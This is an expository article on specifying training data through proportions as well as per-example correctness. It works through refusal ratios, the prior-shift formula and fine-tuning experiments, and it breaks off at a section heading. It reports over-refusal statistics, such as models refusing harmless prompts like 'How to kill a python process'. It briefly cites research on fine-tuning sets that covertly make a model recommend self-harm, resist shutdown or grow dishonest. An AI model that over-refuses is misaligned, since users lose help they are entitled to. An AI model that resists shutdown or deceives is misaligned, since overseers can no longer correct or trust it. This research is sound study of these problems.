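# Specifying intended model behavior through dataset proportions rather than individual examples

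## Two ways to say what training data should be like

A language model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by repeatedly drawing tokens according to those probabilities. Developers choose a body of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that text, rather than anyone programming its answers by hand. A developer who wants a model to explain a medicine's side effects, but not to help poison anyone, must therefore specify much of that behavior through the choice of data.

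Developers can require each training example to be correct, or they can require something of the dataset as a whole, for instance that 30% of the answers be refusals or that every major language appear. Most teams do some of both. A dataset can meet one kind of requirement while badly failing the other.

### How training uses data

Training runs in stages, and an "example" means something different in each. Olmo 3, a family of models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data for every stage in *Olmo 3* (2025). Leading laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

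The first stage is pretraining, in which each example is a document and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, meaning its set of sources and the share of each, contains about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and mathematics. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

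Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Each example is now a prompt with an answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the aim as imitation, in which training makes the written answer more probable, token by token, given the prompt. The SFT set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model has 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642, or about 4%, have prompts from safety collections. This percentage doesn't measure how many examples are refusals, because some prompts on sensitive subjects deserve an answer.

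In preference tuning, an example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3, the better answers came from a large model and the worse ones from a far weaker model. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately left the worse answers unfiltered, reasoning that a mistake can make a useful contrast. Unlike an SFT example, which needs a good answer to be correct, a preference example can be correct even if one of its answers is very bad, as long as the two are in the right order.

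In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, the model writes the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's training used roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage. A program compared math results with reference answers and ran tests on code, while another language model graded open-ended chat. Because the model writes the answers, a standard for the data can cover only the prompts and the scoring. In SFT the developer fixes both the prompt and the answer, so the two kinds of standard are easiest to see at that stage.

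### Refusal, compliance and over-refusal

Refusals are the main example here because they are easy to count and easy to get wrong. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) classifies a model's responses as refusal, where the model declines to engage; safe compliance, where it helps without doing harm; or unsafe compliance, where it produces harmful content. These labels give two error rates: the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that it answers with harmful content.

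Models that over-refuse usually reject harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training that strengthens refusals of harmful prompts can also make a model refuse these harmless ones. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debate about freedom of speech.

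Refusal also comes in degrees. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) distinguishes full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then combines these into two categories for its main analysis. Anyone who sets a refusal ratio also has to decide first how to classify partial responses. For example, if a model declines to name a dose but lists the warning signs of an overdose, the number of refusals depends on whether the developer counts that response as one.

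### Per-example and distributional specifications

A per-example specification requires every training example, taken alone, to meet a standard of correctness. A distributional specification constrains the dataset as a whole, for example by requiring a ratio, a balance between sources or a minimum coverage. Coverage is the range of situations for which the dataset has examples.

Olmo 3's developers used both approaches. For prompts with a checkable instruction, such as a limit on length, they used a per-example rule, running a checker on each answer and keeping the example only if the answer obeyed. Their chat prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from records of real conversations, which contained a lot of role-play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 samples, a character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. The team limited each such character to ten instances, because even if the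 examples were fine individually, there were too many of them.

Engineers who certify safety-critical machines made a similar distinction before chatbots were common. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that there is no unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" to give a pedestrian detector, so the training images become part of the specification, and sometimes all of it. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for the data used in a system that reads railway signals. Each pair of image and label must comply with the intended function, which the paper calls validity, and the dataset as a whole must represent the conditions that trains will meet. One check computes the sun's elevation for each image and compares the histogram of elevations with a target histogram, allowing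 an error of 10% in each category.

Validity specifies what each example should be like, and the histogram specifies how examples should be distributed across the dataset. Picard and colleagues acknowledged the histogram's weak point, which is that someone has to know that the sun's elevation matters. Probably no one would think of the phase of the moon, and a feature that makes no difference to a human driver may make a large difference to a learning algorithm.

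### One notation for both

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put the two kinds of requirement into one formula. Take a feature φ(x) that equals 1 if a text x has some property and 0 if it does not. A requirement then fixes the feature's expected value, that is, its average:

E[φ(x)] = μ

In their example, every text must be about sports, so μ = 1.0 for the feature "about sports", and half the texts must mention a female character, so μ = 0.5 for that feature. They call the first requirement pointwise and the second distributional.

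Khalifa and colleagues constrain the texts that a model writes, and they train the model to meet the constraint, with partial success (a model that wrote 7.4% of its biographies about women, with a target of 50%, reached about 36%). The notation fits training data equally well. For a dataset of N examples, the average simply runs over the examples in the set:

(1/N) · [φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_N)] = μ

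If the required average is 1, φ must equal 1 for every example, because φ never exceeds 1. One failure among 1,000 examples lowers the average to 0.999. Similarly, if the required average is 0, φ must equal 0 for every example. If the required average is between 0 and 1, no individual example can violate the requirement, because other examples can always make up for it.

"No incorrect examples" is therefore also a target proportion, with φ standing for correctness and μ set to 1. This extreme case is easier to check because an inspector can judge each item on its own and reject the dataset after finding one incorrect item. With μ = 0.3, no single item violates the specification, so the inspector has to count across the whole dataset or estimate the proportion from a sample.

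The two kinds of specification also call for different repairs. Khalifa and colleagues show that when all the constraints are pointwise, the solution closest to the original model is a filter that drops every text that fails and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A distributional constraint instead calls for reweighting, which multiplies the weight of every text that has the feature by the same factor and doesn't have to remove any text. To move biographies of women from 7.4% to 50%, that factor is about 12.5, because the odds must rise from 7.4:92.6 to 1:1. The same distinction applies to repairing a dataset. Deleting bad examples can make the dataset fully correct, but fixing a wrong balance takes resampling or new data, and if a topic has no examples, only new data will help.

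Some requirements on a whole set are minimums or maximums rather than exact averages. Coverage is a minimum ("at least 50 examples in each language"), and a cap like the one on Natsuki is a maximum. Both are still distributional because checking them requires a count over the whole set.

### A toy dataset of 1,000 examples

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that refuses harmful requests and answers all others. The developer plans a dataset of 1,000 prompts with responses, spread evenly over ten topics, including medicines. Of the prompts, 300 are harmful and 700 are harmless, so the developer sets a target of 30% refusals. Two contractors each deliver a dataset.

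| | The plan | Misplaced refusals | Missing topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the set | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 700 of 700 | 400 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Correct examples | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Prompts about medicines | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The dataset with misplaced refusals hits the target exactly. It also helps with every harmful request and turns away 300 people who asked for nothing wrong. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write h for the share of harmful prompts, r_H for the refusal rate among them, and r_B for the refusal rate among harmless prompts. Then:

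overall refusal ratio = h · r_H + (1 − h) · r_B

With h = 0.3, the plan gives 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3. The bad dataset gives 0.3 · 0 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.3. The target is one equation with two unknowns, so many datasets satisfy it.

In trained models, too, a large number of refusals is poor evidence that the model refuses the right prompts. Across 21 models with public weights, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

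The developer could fix the target by setting separate refusal rates of 100% for harmful prompts and 0% for harmless ones. But those rates determine whether each example should be a refusal, so the new target is a per-example specification.

The dataset with the missing topic passes that stricter test. All 1,000 answers are right, and so is the refusal ratio. But it contains no question about the safe daily dose of a painkiller, and no request for a dose to slip into someone's drink. An inspector with perfect judgment could read all 1,000 items and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the problem is that examples are missing. Finding the gap takes a list of topics from outside the dataset and a count of the examples for each.

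### Data, model and intention

The phrase "30% refusals" can describe the dataset, the trained model's refusal rate on some set of test prompts, or the behavior the developer wants, and these meanings are easy to confuse. In the toy case, it describes only the dataset, whose proportions the developer chose for training. The developer wants the model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, so if one real request in a thousand is harmful, the ideal model would refuse 0.1% of its traffic.

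Some developers publish their intentions separately. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges a gap between that document and the models in use. Training may lag behind a new version of the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new situation. Better examples would help with the accidental contradictions, and wider coverage would help with some of the unforeseen situations. The last problem can remain even with both, because it concerns what the model learns from the data.

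*Learning by Design* (2021) describes the ideal as examples diverse enough to eliminate every model except those that work as intended. No finite dataset achieves this. For example, many different models could fit the 1,000 examples in the toy dataset without medicines, including one that answers medical questions sensibly and one that refuses them all.

Reading the data more closely may not reveal how it will change a model's behavior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 small fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way, such as making it recommend self-harm or resist being shut down. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted an induced behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a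 frontier language model. The search was designed to find data that would fool a reader, so the count doesn't show how common such sets are in normal work. The paper does cite one case from normal work, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after the model's release to have increased dishonesty.

A developer can check a dataset against either kind of specification before training starts. But users interact only with the trained model, so the developer also needs to know how properties of the data affect properties of the model.

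## How a proportion in the data becomes behavior in the model

Suppose an SFT set contains the same prompt 100 times, with a refusal in 70 copies and a helpful answer in the other 30. Training pushes the model toward refusing that prompt 70% of the time. If the set instead contains 100 different prompts with the same 70/30 split, the model may learn to refuse only the 70 prompts paired with refusals, because it can tell the prompts apart.

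### One prompt with two answers

Pretraining and SFT both minimize a loss called cross-entropy. For each answer in the data, the loss adds −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that answer. This penalty is zero when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. For the repeated prompt, let q be the model's probability of refusing, and treat all refusals as one answer. The average loss is then:

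L(q) = −0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. A model that almost always refuses therefore has a higher loss than one that refuses half the time, because it assigns very low probability to the answers in the 30 copies that have them.

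The same holds for any number of possible answers. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the answers in the data, which does not depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures mismatch and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the data's. Real answers are many tokens long, but the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a model that matches the data at every token also matches it on whole answers.

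In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on American opinion surveys, using the share of respondents who chose each option as the target. The average distance between the model's answer shares and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on new ones.

Ordinary SFT shows the model one written answer at a time, not the proportions. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also tested this case in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for one random number from a stated distribution, using individual draws as the answers. The models' error typically fell by a factor of two to four, even on kinds of distribution absent from training. Training on individual draws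 worked about as well as training on the full target probabilities. Neither study got an exact match, so a developer who puts a 70/30 split in the data should expect the model's rate to move toward 70%, but not to match it exactly.

### Many different prompts

For a whole dataset, write s(x) for the share of examples that have prompt x and L_x for the average loss on that prompt. The total is:

L = Σ_x s(x) · L_x

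If the model can set its answers to each prompt independently, it can minimize every L_x separately. The share s(x) only multiplies L_x by a constant, which doesn't change where the minimum is. In the toy dataset, with 300 harmful prompts refused and 700 harmless ones answered, the ideal solution refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. The same would be true with 30 harmful and 970 harmless prompts, so the ideal solution doesn't depend on the 30% share of harmful prompts.

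This is the best case for a per-example specification, since only the answer to each prompt matters. But it assumes that the model can tell all the prompts apart, has enough capacity to fit them all, and trains until it reaches the minimum. For prompts that are not in the dataset, s(x) = 0 and the loss doesn't directly constrain the answer. In practice each of these assumptions fails to some degree, so the proportions affect the model's behavior again.

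### Where the share of prompts matters

If a nurse and a poisoner type the same question about a lethal dose, the model receives identical text and can only have one refusal rate for both. If the dataset contains 60 such prompts with refusals and 40 with answers, the loss is lowest when the model refuses 60% of the time. The same applies to different prompts that the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish. As long as it responds to "kill" but not to "process", it groups "How to kill a python process" with the violent requests.

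Limited capacity can instead create a threshold, a share of the training mixture below which a model learns almost nothing from a dataset. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text, then tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birth city. For a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies went from near zero at a 30% share to 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training didn't help when the share was small. At a 20% share, the smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

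Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its total loss most by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, and storing any one biography reduces loss less when biographies are a small share of the data. A general rule about when to refuse should take far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, so these thresholds probably don't apply to refusals. They could matter more for a long list of rare exceptions to the rule.

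Proportions also matter whenever training stops short of the minimum, because they set the direction of each step. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) derives the effect of one step. If π_j is the share of source j in the mixture, the expected improvement in the model's fit to source i is approximately:

Δℓ_i ≈ η · Σ_j K_ij · π_j

Here η is the step size, and K_ij measures how much a step on source j helps with source i, which depends on how the two sources change the parameters they share. In one experiment, researchers trained small models on two versions of a public text collection, one with four times the usual weight on code and the other with four times the usual weight on medical papers. They drew two separate sets of documents for each version. In a two-dimensional projection of the models' progress, the paths differed much more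 between the two mixtures than between two sets of documents from the same mixture.

That is fairly direct evidence that a distributional property can affect a model more than the choice of individual documents does, at least in pretraining. The best proportions may also depend on how long training lasts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that simple formulas could predict the loss on each source from the proportions, but that proportions learned on a short run could work poorly in a longer one. Adjusting them during the longer run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases.

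### The prior-shift rule

For prompts that a model can only partly tell apart, there is an exact rule for what a change in proportions does. Let x stand for everything the model can tell about a prompt, and suppose the data refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. The best refusal probability given x is then the probability that a prompt with those features is harmful. By Bayes' rule, its odds are a product of two ratios:

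P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = (N_H / N_B) · p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

The first ratio compares the number of harmful examples, N_H, with the number of harmless ones, N_B. The second compares how common the features x are within each class. If the developer multiplies N_H / N_B by w and leaves the mix of prompts within each class alone, the second ratio stays the same, so the odds of refusal also rise by a factor of w. In terms of probabilities, p becomes:

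p′ = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes.

In the toy dataset, w = 4 means 1,200 harmful examples instead of 300, still with 700 harmless ones.

| Refusal probability before | After w = 4 |
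|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

A prompt whose features don't indicate whether it is harmful starts with a refusal probability of 30%, the share of harmful prompts in the original set. After the dataset changes, that share is 1,200 out of 1,900, or 63%, and the prompt's refusal probability rises to match. For a prompt that looks clearly harmless, the probability rises only from 1% to about 4%. That is a small change for one user, but it means about four times as many refusals of clearly harmless requests.

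The table describes a model that samples its responses. A model that always gives its most probable response refuses when p′ is above 0.5, which happens when the old probability p was above 0.2. Prompts with p between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore switch from always being answered to always being refused. In general, the threshold for p is 1/(1 + w).

Real networks can follow the rule quite well. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes, then tested it on sets in which one class made up only 10% of cases. Correcting the network's outputs with the formula raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

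The condition about the mix within each class is easy to break, though. Suppose one of the ten topics in the toy dataset is weapons, with 30 harmful examples, and the developer reaches 1,200 harmful examples by adding 900 about weapons. The overall ratio still goes up fourfold, but the ratio for weapons goes up by a factor of 31 (from 30 examples to 930), and the ratios for the other nine topics don't change. A model that recognizes the topic would become far more likely to refuse harmless questions about weapons and no more likely to refuse anything else.

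Elkan also warned that the rule describes true probabilities, which a learning algorithm may not estimate well. Rebalancing had little effect on the classifiers produced by the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, so Elkan recommended training on the data as it was and then adjusting the decision threshold. This advice still suits a separate classifier that screens prompts, but it is harder to apply to a model that writes its own refusals, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and there is no single threshold to adjust.

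### Why the effect of weights can fade

Large neural networks can also depart from the prior-shift rule because the effect of weighting can fade during long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other in the loss. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In that experiment, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

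The networks in these experiments were large enough to label every training example correctly, which means that the data was separable for them. Once a network has done that, there is no trade-off between the classes left for the weights to settle. Training continues to lower the loss by making the network more confident. If m is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label, the loss on that example is roughly e^(−m) when m is large. A weight of 4 changes this to:

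4 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.39))

So the weight changes confidence by a fixed 1.39 units, which matters a lot when m is 2 and hardly at all when m is 100.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, made this precise for linear models. On separable data, the boundary between classes converges to the same place whatever the weights, but very slowly, with the remaining differences shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. On data that the model cannot separate, the weights do help determine the final solution. This is why longer training does not remove the 70% split in the opening example, where no model can fit both a refusal and an answer to the identical prompt. If each of the 100 copies had its own wording, a large enough network could memorize all 100 responses. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images in each class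 the wrong label, the weights still had little effect in the end, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

Proportions in the data affect the order in which a network learns, though this effect fades as training continues. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. When the loss gave more weight to the rare digits, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both losses end with the same solution.

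Stopping training early therefore preserves the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the effect, presumably because it keeps the network from becoming more and more confident. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some of it, though they couldn't determine why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve the effect.

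Removing examples had a different effect from changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the images of one class, the trained network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo this. Deleting images removes information about what the class looks like, and weighting the remaining images more heavily can't restore it. So two datasets with the same ratio can have different effects if the developer reached that ratio by copying examples in one and adding new examples in the other.

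Copying an example and raising its weight have similar but not identical effects. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses a small random batch at each step, and under those conditions copying gives less noisy updates than weighting. In their translation experiments, which combined 600,000 English–Romanian sentences with tens of millions in French or Czech, sampling Romanian more often sped up learning but increased the risk of overfitting. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

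For the language models of 2026, the safer assumption is that proportions matter in ordinary SFT. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that repeating selected examples while fine-tuning the small model Phi-2 on mathematics improved its scores on several math benchmarks, so proportions still had an effect when that training stopped. However, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights affected larger networks less than smaller ones. Neither result covers a chat model's refusals over very long training, but fine-tuning is usually short (Baldelli and colleagues used two or three epochs), which is much closer to the early phase of Byrd and Lipton's experiments than to the late one. If proportions do matter, the prior-shift rule gives the direction and rough size of the change, which experiments with different refusal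 ratios can check.

### Proportions under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no written answers to match, so the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply. In the common form set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximizes an average over prompts x from the prompt set and answers y from the model π:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, often the model as it stood after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. It fixes one prompt, requires the answer probabilities to sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. This gives log π = log π_ref + r/β + a constant, or:

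π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. In the formula from *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025), each prompt has its own Z(x). The solution for a prompt has no term for other prompts or for how common that prompt is.

If the reference model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4 and the refusal rate becomes 76%; with β = 0.1 the rate becomes 99.99%. Matching the effect of w = 4 in the prior-shift rule would take a reward difference of β · log 4, or about 1.39β. The final refusal rate on each prompt therefore depends on the reference model, the reward and β, and a 70/30 split among the training prompts doesn't make it 70%.

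Many current systems give a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the ideal solution becomes the filter that Khalifa and colleagues derived for pointwise constraints. Here, that filter only removes the reference model's invalid answers. If a refusal and a careful partial answer both count as valid, the reference model alone determines the balance between them.

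Trained models often miss even this target. A real model usually cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly, and when β is small, the objective gives more weight to raising the share of valid answers than to keeping them in their original proportions. In Dymetman's toy case with three valid answers, a model that is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on one answer scores higher than a model that is 93% valid and keeps nearly the right balance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency toward a single outcome to maximizing expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The next training stage may therefore change a ratio that a developer taught in SFT.

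Prompt shares still have some influence because all prompts use the same parameters. A step that raises the reward on one prompt can change the answers to others, and common kinds of prompt contribute to more steps. The effect is strongest for prompts that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose 60% of such a group are harmful, and the grader gives 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one and 0 otherwise. Refusing then earns an average reward of 0.6, and answering earns 0.4. SFT on correct responses would lead to a refusal rate of 60%. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that refuses half the time, leads to 88%. If only 40% of the group are harmful, SFT gives 40% and reinforcement learning gives 12%. With a smaller β, these rates move even closer to 100% and 0%. A modest change in the prompt set can therefore reverse the model's behavior when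 harmful and harmless prompts are nearly balanced, while a change from 80% harmful to 90% makes almost no difference.

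## Experiments on the ratio of refusals to compliance

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added harmful prompts paired with safe answers to ordinary instruction data. A few hundred of these examples made the models much safer, but larger numbers also made them refuse harmless requests. Later papers turned this into rules of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* summarizes the result by saying that about 5% refusal examples are often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that over-refusal increases beyond 2,000 safety examples.

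For *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei repeated the experiment on newer models, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to 75%. All three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. On OR-Bench, a large collection of such prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 66%.

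Refusals of harmful prompts and of their harmless look-alikes rose together during training. The two kinds of prompt had highly similar effects on the model's parameters throughout SFT. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% partway through.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

An obvious remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Li and colleagues varied the numbers of these examples and of safety examples, starting from a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions and no safety data. With safety examples alone, increasing their number from 600 to 1,800 reduced unsafe answers to harmful validation prompts from 2.75% to 0.70%. Over-refusal hardly changed, staying between 11.4% and 13.0%.

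They then added between 600 and 1,400 look-alikes. Each cell gives the unsafe rate, followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Safety examples | 600 look-alikes | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90% / 3.2% | 1.95% / 2.0% | 1.55% / 2.2% | 1.60% / 1.2% | 1.50% / 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1.45% / 4.0% | 1.45% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 1.4% | 1.20% / 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 1.15% / 5.0% | 1.10% / 2.4% | 1.10% / 4.2% | 1.10% / 2.0% | 1.05% / 1.6% |

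Li and colleagues chose 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes. The table clearly supports adding look-alikes, since even 600 cut over-refusal from about 12% to between 3% and 5%. It gives little reason to prefer 1,200 of each to nearby mixtures. The validation set had 500 harmless prompts, so over-refusal rates of 1.4% and 1.0% correspond to seven and five refusals. With 1,400 safety examples, over-refusal rises from 2.4% to 4.2% and then falls to 2.0% as look-alikes are added, which is probably noise.

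The low rates also depended on the test. When Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on the chosen 2,400 examples and tested it on XSTest, a standard set of 250 hand-written look-alikes, it refused 34.8% of them. That experiment used different training settings as well as different prompts. Unlike XSTest's prompts, the validation look-alikes came from the same process that generated the training examples.

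### The trade-off curve

Li and colleagues also kept the total at 2,400 examples and compared the even split of safety examples and look-alikes with each type alone. The rates below are averages over six tests with harmful prompts and five with harmless ones.

| Safety examples | Look-alikes | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
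| 0 | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with look-alikes raises harmful compliance by 2.3 percentage points and lowers over-refusal by 28.8 points. Replacing the other half raises harmful compliance by another 23.0 points and lowers over-refusal by only 9.6. Because these changes are so uneven, a mixture does much better than either kind of example alone.

Which of these three datasets is best depends on how bad harmful compliance is relative to over-refusal. Suppose one percentage point of harmful compliance is as bad as c points of over-refusal. The data can't determine c, so the developer has to choose it. The even split is best when c is between about 0.4 and 12.5. A developer who thinks harmful compliance is 20 times worse should choose safety examples alone, despite the 56.5% over-refusal rate.

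Changing the ratio moves a model along the tradeoff curve between harmful compliance and over-refusal, while changing the examples can shift the whole curve. Li and colleagues built another set of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes from the same sources, but chose the features that guided the selection using a language model's labels. Harmful compliance was almost the same, at 4.5%, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. They also trained on WildJailbreak, which has both kinds of example. Using all 262,000 examples instead of a random 2,400 lowered harmful compliance from 17.7% to 10.8% and over-refusal from 36.8% to 28.5%.

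This helps explain why Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two errors across 21 models. A trade-off within one training recipe may not appear when comparing models trained with different recipes, because each may have a different curve.

The starting model also matters. Trained with the same settings on the same even split of 2,400 examples, Qwen3.5-9B-Base became noticeably more permissive than the Llama model. It ended at 9.7% harmful compliance and 15.9% over-refusal, compared with 4.4% and 27.7% for the Llama model.

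### A ratio of prompts without answers

The best-known recent optimum, 2:1 to 3:1, is for a ratio other than refusals to compliance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes an extra training stage before SFT that teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. This stage mainly uses the prompts and doesn't teach refusals. Its loss, computed halfway through the network, pushes the two groups' internal representations apart and pulls those within each group together. Ordinary SFT with 1,000 refusals follows.

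In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers kept the number of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones at 250, all from XSTest, and varied the number of harmful prompts. The compliance column shows the average across five benchmarks of similar harmless prompts.

| Harmful prompts to look-alikes | Harmful prompts | Compliance with look-alikes | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
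| 1:1 | 250 | 84% | 80% |
| 2:1 | 500 | 92% | 81% |
| 3:1 | 750 | 88% | 80% |
| 5:1 | 1,250 | 86% | 79% |

Safety hardly changed, so the ratios differed mainly in over-refusal. The paper attributes the 1:1 result to having only 250 harmful prompts, too few to represent the variety of harmful requests. It attributes the 5:1 result to harmful prompts dominating the loss, which left the look-alikes with little influence.

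The first explanation is about the number of harmful prompts rather than the ratio. With 500 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, the ratio would again be 1:1, but the supposed shortage would be gone. Because only one group changed size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the ratio. The second explanation fits poorly with the paper's description of a sampler that balances the groups in each batch. If that sampler was active in this test too, a 5:1 dataset would still have produced roughly balanced batches.

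Separating the prompts first worked better than adding look-alikes to the SFT data. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding XSTest prompts with helpful answers raised compliance on XSTest only from 73% to 75%, even though the test overlapped with the training data. With the extra stage, at a 2:1 ratio, compliance reached 98%. Training on XSTest prompts partly explains the improvement on that benchmark, but compliance also rose on the other four.

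### When more safety data makes a model less safe

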